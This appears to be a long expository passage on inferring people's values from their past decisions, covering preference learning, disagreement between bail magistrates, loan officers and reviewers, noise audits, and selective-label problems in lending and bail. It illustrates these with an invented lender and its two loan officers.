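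A realistic account probably needs a longer program. It has to specify which mistakes the person makes, how large they are and when they occur, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. They assume a "reasonable" language, which seems fair because an analyst would already need to know the right answer to design a language that makes it so short.

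The theorem is less worrying for a lender than it first appears, because nobody would believe that a loan officer wants defaults and keeps failing to get them. However, our reason for rejecting that explanation comes from what we know about lenders, not from the record. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

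Common sense helps less in choosing between the cautious officer and the pessimistic one, because both are believable. An analyst who preferred simpler explanations would choose "weighs defaults nine to one" over "weighs defaults four to one and misjudges the odds by a factor of 2.25", and could therefore mistake a forecasting error for one of the lender's values.

### How much a wrong model of the decider matters

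No model of human choice is exactly right, so we need to know how wrong a model can be before the goals inferred from it become useless. Theoretical results are mostly discouraging. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), summarizing earlier work, reports that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always yields an incorrect reward. In some settings with a continuous range of actions, tiny errors in the model can cause enormous errors in the reward.

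The cut-off formula can turn a small forecasting error into a large error in the inferred weight of a default. A cut-off of 0.50 implies that a default counts as much as a repaid loan, and a cut-off of 0.51 implies nearly the same. But a cut-off of 0.98 implies that a default counts 49 times as much, and 0.99 implies 99 times. For a lender whose borrowers nearly always repay, a forecasting error of one percentage point could therefore double the weight it appears to give a default.

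*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a more encouraging result for experts who are only slightly mistaken about the goal. If a reward close to the true one explains what the expert does, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the expert's own. The pessimistic officer doesn't meet this condition, because the refusals fit a weight of nine and the true weight is four.

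*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the one they actually have. The analyst still gets a precise-looking number, and the software may not warn that it could be wrong.

New staff create a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to choose well. If the analyst assumes only that they will eventually do nearly as well as possible, their behaviour shows which action they prefer in each situation but, in general, nothing about how strongly. A trainee's files might therefore show which applicants the trainee came to favour but not how heavily the trainee weighed a default.

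### Including mistakes in the model

One response is to infer the mistakes along with the goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for imaginary people walking around a small map to find somewhere to eat. Its model allowed for false beliefs, such as believing that a closed noodle shop was open, and for temptation, where a treat seems more attractive up close than it did from a distance.

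In one test, a walker went to a doughnut shop on two outings and a vegetarian café on one. A model that left out temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. A model that included it gave a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café, because the walker might have given in to temptation on both of the other outings. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour, who rated explanations involving temptation highest. This shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's. It doesn't show that the model or the people are right, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against.

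The method needs a list of possible mistakes and an initial probability for each. For the lender, an analyst could add pessimism to the list by letting k vary, but the decisions depend only on k × l/g. Once this product is known from the record to be 9, the calculation would still give probabilities for how much of it is due to caution and how much to pessimism, but that division would depend entirely on the analyst's initial probabilities.

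*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes the simpler adjustment of varying β from case to case so that choices distorted by bias count for less. A lender might do this for decisions made at the end of a long day. But it would have to know which decisions were unreliable, and the method would not correct for an officer who is equally pessimistic all day.

### Why doubtful cases reveal the most

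Laidlaw and Russell (2021) argue in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decisions reveal more about values when the evidence is uncertain. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests leave no doubt, every doctor makes the same choice, whatever they think about the harm of unnecessary treatment. When the evidence is mixed, doctors who worry more about missing a heart attack will treat more patients. How likely a heart attack must be before a doctor treats the patient shows how that doctor weighs missing a heart attack against treating someone unnecessarily.

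They prove that, for someone who decides optimally, an analyst can find the cut-off to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how densely cases are packed around the cut-off. Suppose the lender's applicants have chances of repaying spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, which makes d equal to 2. To find a cut-off to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the analyst needs 93 decisions. If cases near the cut-off are ten times rarer, the number rises to 923. And if every case is clear, no number of decisions is enough. Even a good estimate of the cut-off leaves some doubt about values, since 0.90 give or take 0.02 means a weight on default of anywhere from about 7 to 11.5.

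This result changes how to interpret GRADE's accuracy, which was very high on clear cases and much lower on borderline ones. The borderline applicants' files could have revealed the most about the committee's priorities.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the decider and the analyst know the true probabilities. They relax this assumption only to allow for deciders who ignore some of the information, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An analyst can still recover such a person's values, given more data and some technical conditions, as long as the person makes the best possible use of the information they do consider. The pessimistic officer doesn't, so the method would give a weight of nine.

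### Testing whether any values fit

An analyst can also test whether any reasonable explanation fits the decisions, without choosing one. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test of whether a person's decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs and some set of preferences. It applies the test to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based on their risk of failing to appear in court.

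The test checks whether the judge released riskier defendants while detaining less risky ones. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk is below some threshold. Then, however we group the defendants, those released will miss court at a rate no higher than the threshold, and those detained would have missed it at a rate no lower. If 40% of the released defendants in one group missed court, and at most 25% of the detained defendants in another would have, no threshold fits the decisions. The judge could have had fewer missed appearances without detaining more people, so the decisions are inconsistent with any way of weighing missed appearances against detentions.

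The test lets the threshold depend on certain traits, such as age, in case the judge is deliberately more lenient towards young people. It also allows for the judge having any amount of extra information about the risk. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so Rambachan limits the range of possible outcomes by comparing stricter and more lenient judges who received similar cases.

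*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the data in detail. They cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. The main sample has 569,265 cases and 265 judges, and the test uses the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 of the cases. After a correction for running many tests at once, between five and eight of the 25 judges (at least 20%) made decisions that no combination of allowed preferences and accurate beliefs could explain. The number depended on which traits the preferences could take into account.

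These judges didn't distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The largest violations were all among the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and the fifth with the highest, and the test found no problem with decisions about the rest. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm that decided only the cases at these two extremes would do at least as well as the judges, on a measure that combines missed appearances and detentions. Automating all of their decisions could produce worse results.

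The test depends on which traits the analyst assumes can affect a judge's preferences. If every recorded trait might affect them, nearly any pattern of decisions can be explained, since the judge could have a separate threshold for each kind of defendant. The same is true if the analyst sets no limits on what detained defendants might have done if released. Rambachan and Ludwig add that traits missing from the data could distort the results. For example, if a defendant's family situation made detention more harmful and also made the person likelier to miss court, a judge who took this into account might look mistaken. They got similar results under several assumptions, which supports the finding, but they could not test every possibility. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the finding may not apply to its judges today.

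A judge who passes the test may still have false beliefs. The pessimistic loan officer would pass, because approving everyone above 0.9 puts the applicants in the right order and is consistent with accurate forecasts and a weight of nine. The test can detect mistakes that change the order of cases, but not ones that shift every forecast in the same direction.

To detect that kind of mistake, the analyst needs to know either the officer's goals or the officer's beliefs from some other source. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players were trying to win the game, and could then infer from their serves how well they thought each kind of serve would work. A lender could do the reverse by having its officers record their estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying before they decide. If the borrowers an officer gives an 80% chance repay 90% of the time, the officer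 is too pessimistic. Officers might shade their estimates to justify decisions they had already made, but even imperfect estimates would give the lender information it can't get from approvals and refusals alone.

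## When the deciders disagreed

The methods described so far treat a decision record as the work of one decider, or pool many people's decisions. If those people applied different standards, it isn't clear whose standard a model has learned. It is hard to measure how much they differed, because most institutions give each case to one person, so nobody knows what a colleague would have decided.

### Bail magistrates in Harris County

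Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, changed its bail system in 2019 after a long lawsuit. Most people arrested there for minor offences now go free promptly without a hearing. Others, such as people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, go before a magistrate. The magistrate either releases them on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or sets an amount of money they must put up first. Magistrates used to follow a price list in the vast majority of cases, but they now have real discretion.

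In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 of these decisions by 21 magistrates, who granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them. The researchers modeled each magistrate's rulings with decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24, that end in a predicted ruling. Very different trees can fit the same rulings about equally well, so they collected every tree of up to five levels that scored within 1% of the best one. This gave them between 7 and 1,188 trees for each magistrate.

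The researchers then looked for rulings that none of a magistrate's trees predicted correctly. These made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases and about 18% of all cases. They read 100 of these rulings and attributed every one to errors or missing information in the data, so they excluded all such cases from the rest of the analysis. A single small tree then matched 75% to 100% of each magistrate's remaining rulings, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

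Those last figures make the magistrates look more rule-bound than they were, because removing the cases that every good tree gets wrong is certain to raise the next tree's accuracy. For Magistrate 4, the best tree matched 66% of rulings before the removal, and a similar tree matched 92% afterwards.

Age helped predict the rulings of all 21 magistrates, and the number of previous warrants was important for 19, but what else mattered, and how much, varied widely between them. Trees built for Magistrate 16 were wrong about 6% of the time on that magistrate's own cases, and far more often on the cases of Magistrates 1 and 8. Trees for Magistrates 4 and 9 gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. Across all ages, the study's figures imply that the two sets disagreed more than half the time.

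The researchers also compared actual rulings by taking a case and finding two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues report that the same magistrate gave similar cases the same ruling 76% of the time, although in their detailed results most magistrates fall between 60% and 80%. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the paper describes as close to random guessing.

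The baseline for these numbers should be about 71%, not 50%, because when 82.5% of cases end in refusal, two cases picked at random have the same result that often (0.825² + 0.175²). The 76% is only a little above this baseline, and the 55% is surprisingly far below it. Perhaps magistrates with few cases and high rates of release pulled the 55% down, since every pair of magistrates counted equally. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because both come from the same sets of cases. Part of the gap may still reflect overall severity, because a magistrate who refuses nearly everyone will nearly always be self-consistent.

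Differences in the cases may also explain some of the gap. A program trained to guess which magistrate had heard a case was right 12.7% of the time, against 4.8% by chance, so the magistrates saw somewhat different mixes of defendants. Immigration holds and poverty were among the features that varied most between magistrates, and many of the strongest patterns of disagreement involved such features. The study provides good evidence that these magistrates applied different rules, but weaker evidence of how much they differed.

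### Giving everyone the same file

The direct way to measure disagreement is to have several people judge the same file independently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues call this a noise audit, where noise means unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. An audit gives stronger evidence than matching similar cases, because two assaults that look alike in court data may have differed greatly in violence. If two people reach different answers from the same file, the difference has to come from the people.

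*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote several realistic cases, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. To keep people from discussing the cases, everyone at a firm did this on the same day, and nobody knew that the exercise was about consistency. For every pair of employees, the researchers then divided the difference between their values by the average of the two. For example, values of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the gap is 50%.

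Executives at the two firms expected gaps of 5% to 10%. The actual averages were 48% and 60%. Experience made little difference, since employees with at least five years in the job had average gaps of 46% and 62%.

An audit at an insurance company gave similar results. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median gap of 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters valuing the same claim. The article reviews a book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected. The median answer was 10%. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology, in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (2022), that the insurer had been completely unaware of the problem.

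These audits concern amounts of money, whereas a lender or magistrate often has to say yes or no. The closest equivalent for yes-or-no decisions comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose organisers have twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In 2014 they disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. With about 23% of papers accepted, committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

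The committees agreed on three papers in four, but most of those were papers they both rejected. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in 2014 the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Some disagreements were narrow. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if we exclude papers that one committee marked as a near miss or a marginal acceptance and the other decided the opposite way.

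An audit doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to looking at the back of a shooting target, where you can see that the shots are scattered without knowing where the bull's-eye is. For the same reason, an audit can't show which decider was right. Audits are also usually small, and people may judge an invented case differently from a real customer's.

### Different kinds of disagreement

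Deciders can disagree for several reasons. Sibony distinguishes three in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Some people are consistently more generous than others, some give different answers on different days, and some react differently to particular kinds of case. A model fitted to many decisions tends to average out the day-to-day changes, as Goldberg's models of psychologists did. Stable differences between people need not average out in this way. The model learns a mixture of their standards, in proportions that depend on who handled which cases.

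Stable differences between deciders seem to be common. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found large differences between the people who rated scientific papers, often because raters consistently weighted the papers' qualities differently. All the papers had already passed some test of quality, so there was less difference between them to find. Kahneman similarly said in a podcast interview with the economist Steve Levitt that each judge can be thought of as biased in a particular way.

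Stable differences may also reflect values. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that a strict judge may care more about preventing a crime by someone released, and a lenient judge more about not jailing someone who would have done no harm. Neither has to be mistaken about the risk. However, the review also describes a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of New York bail decisions, in which the extra people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of predicted risk. The differences between these judges therefore cannot be explained only by stricter judges setting a lower cutoff on a shared scale of risk.

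Whether an institution should want less variation depends on the task. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, point out that differences between people can carry valuable information about their knowledge, experience and moral views, but that we expect insurers and credit-rating agencies to treat identical cases alike. A loan applicant has good reason to object if the decision depends on which officer handles the application.

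### What a pooled model does with the two officers

At the invented lender, officer A approved 60% of thin files and officer B approved 20%. Together they approved 200 of 500, or 40%. Suppose the lender trains one model on all 1,000 decisions, without recording who made them, and has it return the more likely decision for each type of file. The model approves every long file, because the officers approved 80% of those, and refuses every thin one.

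This matches the officers' decisions on 400 long files and 300 thin ones, or 70% of the record. No other fixed rule based only on file length would match more. Yet the model is harsher on thin files than either officer. It approves none of them, while even B, the stricter officer, approved one in five. A manager who looked only at the total number of approvals might not notice, because the model also approves the 100 long files that the officers refused, which brings its approvals to half of all applications, the same share as B's.

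Whether people with little credit history can borrow also depends on how the lender divided the work between the officers. If A had handled more than three-quarters of the thin files, the officers would have approved more than half of them overall, and the model would have approved them all, without any change in either officer's standard.

The lender could instead keep the 40% as a probability, so that the model flags thin files as doubtful and a person can review them. But the pooled figure doesn't show why they are doubtful. The two officers might each approve 40% of thin files, perhaps because they notice something in the better ones, or A might approve 80% and B none. The lender would want to respond differently in each case.

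The lender could also use the probability directly and approve 40% of thin files at random. This preserves the overall approval rate but matches individual decisions less often. The expected match is 52% for thin files (0.4² + 0.6²) and 68% for long files treated the same way, or 60% overall. A random denial is also hard to defend to the applicant.

Another option is to train a separate model for each officer. A's model approves all thin files and matches 350 of A's 500 decisions. B's model refuses them all and matches 400 of B's 500. Together the two models match 75% of the record.

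| How the lender uses the record | Long files approved | Thin files approved | Expected match with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, likelier answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| One model, random draw at the recorded rates | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Separate models of A and B | 100% by both | 100% by A's, 0% by B's | 75% |

With separate models, the lender can run every new application through both and see where the predictions differ, much as Manchanda and colleagues did with their magistrates. It still has to choose between them for thin files. Separate models also exaggerate the conflict, since A refused 40% of these applicants and B approved some. Keeping each officer's probability of approval, 60% for A and 20% for B, avoids the exaggeration. All of this depends on having enough cases per person and a record of who made each decision, which the US retention rule for lenders does not require.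 Even with more than 22,000 bail hearings, the Harris County study had to leave out three magistrates who had decided too few.

Pooling can still be worthwhile. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the New York bail study, a model trained only to predict judges' decisions was better at reducing crime than the judges were. Goldberg had found the same effect on a much smaller scale. But in both studies the researchers had an outcome to check against, and the law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. When deciders legitimately pursue different aims, there may be no agreed outcome to show that the pooled model is better.

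### Whether a group has one set of values

Sometimes the lender's officers have no consistent view as a group. Suppose the lender hires a third officer, C, and has all three judge every file. They agree that an applicant should get a loan only if both income and credit history are sound. They judge one applicant as follows.

| | Is the income sound? | Is the history sound? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
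| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent. But a majority thinks the income is sound, a majority thinks the history is sound, and a majority refuses the loan, which contradicts the rule that all three officers accept. They disagree only about the facts of one file, not about values.

This doesn't happen often with three officers and two questions. If every officer answered both questions by tossing a coin, it would happen in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of cases. With more questions, it can happen in more ways.

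A cleverer way to count votes won't solve the lender's problem either. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any procedure that meets three modest-looking conditions will sometimes leave the group with contradictory views, or with no view on some question. The procedure must accept any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent. It must give every member equal weight. And it must settle every question in the same way, based only on the members' answers to that question.

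In practice a group gives up one of the conditions. The lender could let the officers vote on income and history and then apply the rule, and this applicant would get the loan. It could let them vote only on the loan, and the applicant would be refused. Or it could let a senior officer decide. All three methods are consistent, and committees use each of them.

A builder of an AI system makes the same choice, perhaps without realising it. A model trained on final decisions learns to refuse applicants like this one. If the builder instead trains one model on the officers' judgments of income and another on their judgments of history, and then combines the two with the lender's rule, the system approves. Both systems reproduce the majority faithfully. If the files contain only final decisions, the builder can't even see the problem, because B's and C's refusals look like agreement. (Courts have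 a related difficulty with contradictory precedents, and have developed rules about which one to follow.)

### What happens when officers compare applicants

Preference learning, which infers scores from comparisons between two options, also combines people's views. Some of what affects their choices may be missing from the training data, such as which officer made a comparison or what that officer was trying to achieve. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this hidden context. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, they prove that standard preference learning then combines the different views by a voting rule called the Borda count.

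Under a Borda count, an option earns a point each time a voter places it above another option. Suppose the lender has money for one more loan, and five officers rank three applicants, X, Y and Z. Three officers care most about income and rank them X, Y, Z. The other two care most about credit history and rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Points from the three income officers | Points from the two history officers | Total |
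|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Y wins, although three of the five officers consider X the best applicant. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for learning from comparisons, gives the same order if every officer compares every pair. Its best-fitting scores imply that an officer will prefer Y to X about 58% of the time, but the officers did so 40% of the time. If Z withdraws and the lender repeats the exercise, X wins by three to two. So the choice between X and Y depends on whether Z, whom nobody puts first, is in the data.

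No officer puts Y last, and many people would think it a fair compromise, but the lender never decided to settle disagreements this way. It might have preferred a simple majority, or it might have decided that credit history matters more than income and followed the two officers.

A Borda count can also reward dishonesty. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this research, one of the researchers points out that people have an incentive to misstate their preferences to influence the result. If the three income officers pretend to think Y is the worst applicant, Y drops to 4 points, Z rises to 5, and X wins with 6. This is mainly a danger when people know a model will learn from their comparisons, so it's less likely in old files, whose writers had no such model in mind.

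*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, takes its title from the researchers' remedy. Their model estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of the usual single score. A wide range for X would show the lender that officers see X very differently, but the lender would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

Recording who made each comparison would also help. Without names, comparisons between two options can completely hide a split. If half the officers rank the applicants X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, every comparison comes out even, as it would if they had all chosen at random. Asking each officer to pick the best of the three would reveal the two camps, because nobody would pick Y. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026)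 likewise argues for comparing three options when people differ in ways the data don't show.

### Learning only where experts agree

A lender might try to reduce the disagreement before it trains a model. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested ways of doing this with 643 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments. Software showed some participants pairs of apartments that they had ranked in the opposite order from most people, and asked them to look again. Their revised estimates were more accurate, and closer to one another's, than those of people who reviewed their estimates one at a time. Giving participants a computer's price estimate worked even better, but that requires a model trained on real prices. The comparison method needs only other people's estimates, so a lender could try it on files that have no known right answer. The participants were not professional appraisers,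 though, and loan officers with settled views may be harder to persuade.

Another approach learns from deciders only where they agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) develops it for a child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Existing software helps them by predicting whether a child will end up in foster care, because that outcome is in the data. But for some children in danger, foster care would be the wrong response, and a home visit or other support could help. Experienced call workers may recognise these cases when the software misses them.

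Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can count how often two workers agree. The researchers estimate it in two steps.

The method first trains a model to predict the workers' decisions, then keeps the cases where the model gives one answer a very high probability, for example at least 95%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, workers made that decision in at least 95% of such cases. If cases were assigned to workers at random, this would be good evidence that the workers agree. Lower probabilities aren't good evidence that they disagree, because the model may just be poor at predicting their decisions. The method therefore doesn't identify where workers disagree.

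If cases aren't assigned at random, one person may have handled nearly all the cases of some kind. A worker on the night shift might always send a certain type of report for investigation, and the model would predict that decision with high confidence, without any evidence of what colleagues would do. So the researchers also calculate how much each prediction would change if they gave one worker's decisions slightly more weight. They keep a case if no worker has a noticeable effect on the prediction, or if the influence is spread over many workers whose decisions mostly shift it in the same direction.

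The worker's decision becomes the label for cases that pass, and the outcome becomes the label for the rest. A new model then trains on the combined labels. The researchers also describe a version in which the system makes no recommendation when experts agree and leaves those cases to people.

In the hotline's data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found high-risk cases that workers recognised but the foster-care outcome did not fully capture. For these cases, their method significantly improved precision, which is the share of a model's flags that are correct.

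They also prove that combining the labels brings a model closer to the real aim on average, as long as experts' decisions, when experts agree, are a better guide to that aim than the outcome is. The proof is simple, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether this condition holds. The researchers stress that past decisions cannot show whether it does, since experts may agree because they know something or because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice.

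The method does offer some protection against prejudice that affects only some decisions, but the more consistently officers discriminate, the more likely the model is to learn from it. If officers refused 80% of applicants from one district and 50% of similar applicants from elsewhere, neither group would reach the 95% mark, so the model would not take its labels from those refusals. If they refused 97% of applicants from the district, the model would treat those refusals as expert knowledge.

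At the invented lender, the method would at first get no labels from the officers' decisions, because even long files have an approval rate of only 80%. It would need more detail about the files. Suppose 300 of the 500 long files also show a steady income, and A and B each approved 98% of those. The model can use "approve" as the label for these 300, and the lender could check the agreement by giving both officers a few of the same files. The thin files would still not qualify, so for them the method relies instead on whether borrowers repaid, which the lender knows only for the 200 applicants whom A or B approved.

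## Missing cases and unknown outcomes

If past decisions are unreliable, an institution can train a model on their outcomes instead, but those decisions still determine which outcomes are known. The invented lender knows the outcomes only for loans it made, and its officers chose who got them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that anyone who tests a replacement for a decision system has to use data that the existing system produced.

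### How cases go missing

Refused applicants are only part of what a record lacks. Some people never apply, perhaps because the lender turned down a friend with a similar history. Others withdraw halfway through. US mortgage lenders have to report withdrawn applications, but many institutions just close the file. Most legal disputes settle before judgment, especially when both sides can see who would win. The cases that judges decide are therefore doubtful more often than disputes in general, and a model trained on judgments has few easy disputes to learn from.

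Deleting old files, as US lenders may do after about two years, can make a lender's record look better than it was. Suppose a lender made 100 loans four years ago, 20 of the borrowers defaulted within a year, and the lender has since deleted the files on its closed accounts. The 80 remaining files all belong to borrowers who are still paying, so anyone who studied only those files would conclude that such loans never default. Judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter is called survivorship bias.

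A lender can stop deleting files and ask people why they withdrew, but it can't find out how a refused applicant would have handled the loan. This is the problem of selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, distinguish two forms of it. In the first, the outcome exists but stays hidden. A patient whom a doctor never tested for a disease either has it or doesn't, and another doctor could still find out. In the second, the outcome exists only if the decision is favourable, as with repayment of a loan.

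### What two officers reveal about refused applicants

Suppose the lender now checks how the two officers' thin-file loans turned out. Each officer had received 250 thin files at random.

| | Approved | Repaid | Refused | Possible repayment rate for all 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 150 | 120 (80%) | 100 | 48% to 88% |
| Officer B | 50 | 45 (90%) | 200 | 18% to 98% |

Comparing A and B on repayment alone leaves out the 200 people B refused, some of whom would have been good customers. B looks like the better judge on this measure because, with the same $100 gain and $400 loss as before, B's loans made $2,500 and A's only broke even.

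The last column comes from taking the two extremes. If everyone A refused would have defaulted, 120 of A's 250 applicants would repay, or 48%. If they would all have repaid, the figure is 220, or 88%. In general,

repaid / all ≤ true rate ≤ (repaid + refused) / all

The distance between the limits is the officer's refusal rate, which is why a lenient officer's files reveal more.

Because the lender assigned files at random, A's narrower range should also hold for B's applicants, apart from chance differences. Between 120 and 220 of B's 250 applicants would have repaid. B's borrowers account for 45 of those, so between 75 and 175 of the 200 people B refused would have repaid.

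Further assumptions narrow the range. If both officers rank applicants in the same order and A just goes further down the list, A's best 50 borrowers are like B's, so about 45 of them repaid. That leaves 75 repaid loans among A's other 100, or 75%. If the people A refused would have repaid at no higher a rate, at most 195 of the 250 would repay, or 78%. An analyst could also extend the trend in a straight line. Repayment falls from 90% in the top fifth of the list to 75% in the next two-fifths, and at the same pace it would be 55% in the last two-fifths and 70% overall. This extrapolation is a guess, because nobody in the last two-fifths got a loan.

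Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat random assignment as what economists call an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other link to the outcome. Under one further condition, they can calculate an exact answer. With two officers, their formula divides the difference in repaid loans by the difference in approvals, both as shares of all applicants:

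(0.48 − 0.18) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.75

This is the 75% repayment rate of the extra people A approved, applied to everyone with a thin file. That step is valid only if A's extra leniency was unrelated to an applicant's chance of repaying, which is unlikely if the officers were ranking people by risk. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and also derive limits for when those conditions fail.

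Ordinary training would ignore all of this. Of the 200 thin-file borrowers with known results, 165 repaid, or 82.5%. The lender breaks even at 80%, so a model trained only on these results would recommend approving every thin file. If the officers do share a ranking, at most 78% of all thin-file applicants would repay, and the lender would lose money. The model would overestimate repayment among the people the officers turned down because it has no examples of them.

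### Testing a model on a lenient decider's cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduces contraction, a way to compare a model with human deciders without guessing any missing results. To test a model against B, the lender would start with the 150 thin-file loans that A approved, all of which have known results. The model ranks them by risk, and the lender removes the 100 riskiest. That leaves 50 approvals out of 250, the same rate as B's. The lender then compares how many of the 50 were repaid with B's 45.

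If 48 had repaid, the model would appear to choose better than B, although with groups this small a difference of three loans could easily be luck. The method can't test a model that would approve more people than A did. It also can't test the model's predictions about the 100 people A refused, because they stay refused whatever the model predicts. The researchers tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

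Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea in their study of New York bail decisions. They trained a model on released defendants to predict from age, charges, criminal history and other recorded facts who would fail to appear in court. Courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could start with the defendants a lenient judge released and use the model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they simulated results under several assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their files suggested.

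Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report estimates that choosing by predicted risk could have reduced crime, which the study mostly measured as missed court appearances, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Racial disparities would also have fallen. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

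These gains come from simulations in which the only purpose of bail decisions is to prevent missed appearances and new crimes. By that standard, a judge who released a riskier defendant to save that person's job would seem to have made an error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the problem of omitted payoffs. The problem is smaller in New York because the law limits what bail judges may consider, and the estimates held up when the researchers allowed for judges favouring people who were employed or married. Sentencing is harder, since judges must also consider punishment and deterrence.

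The invented lender has the same difficulty. A's thin-file loans made no profit. That looks like poor judgment if the lender wants to make money, but A did what the lender wanted if its goal is to serve as many people with little credit history as it can without losing money.

Other studies are less favourable to algorithms. The same review describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that many US courts use. The score made more mistakes than the judges did about who would reoffend, and following it would have led to harsher use of cash bail than necessary. The New York result is evidence for one carefully built model, so a court considering a different tool would have to test it on the court's own cases.

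### Guessing how refused applicants would have done

Lenders often fill in the missing results through reject inference. They estimate how refused applicants would have performed, add the estimates to their data and train the model again. At the invented lender, A and B together refused 300 of the 500 thin files, so the retrained model depends heavily on what the lender assumes about those applicants.

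| Assumption about the 300 refused applicants | Share of them who would repay | Share of all 500 who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| They would all default | 0% | 33% |
| They are like the approved applicants | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Their odds of repaying are half as good | 70% | 75% |
| Repayment keeps falling at the same pace down the officers' list | 62% | 70% |

The lender can rule out the harshest assumption, because A's files show that at least about 48% of thin-file applicants would repay. Assuming that refused applicants are like approved ones adds no information, because the lender is then training the model on its own predictions. Multiplying the odds of repayment by a factor below 1 is a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to choose the factor, which nobody has measured. The lending decision depends on that choice, since thin files as a group clear the lender's 80% break-even rate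 only if the factor is above about 0.77.

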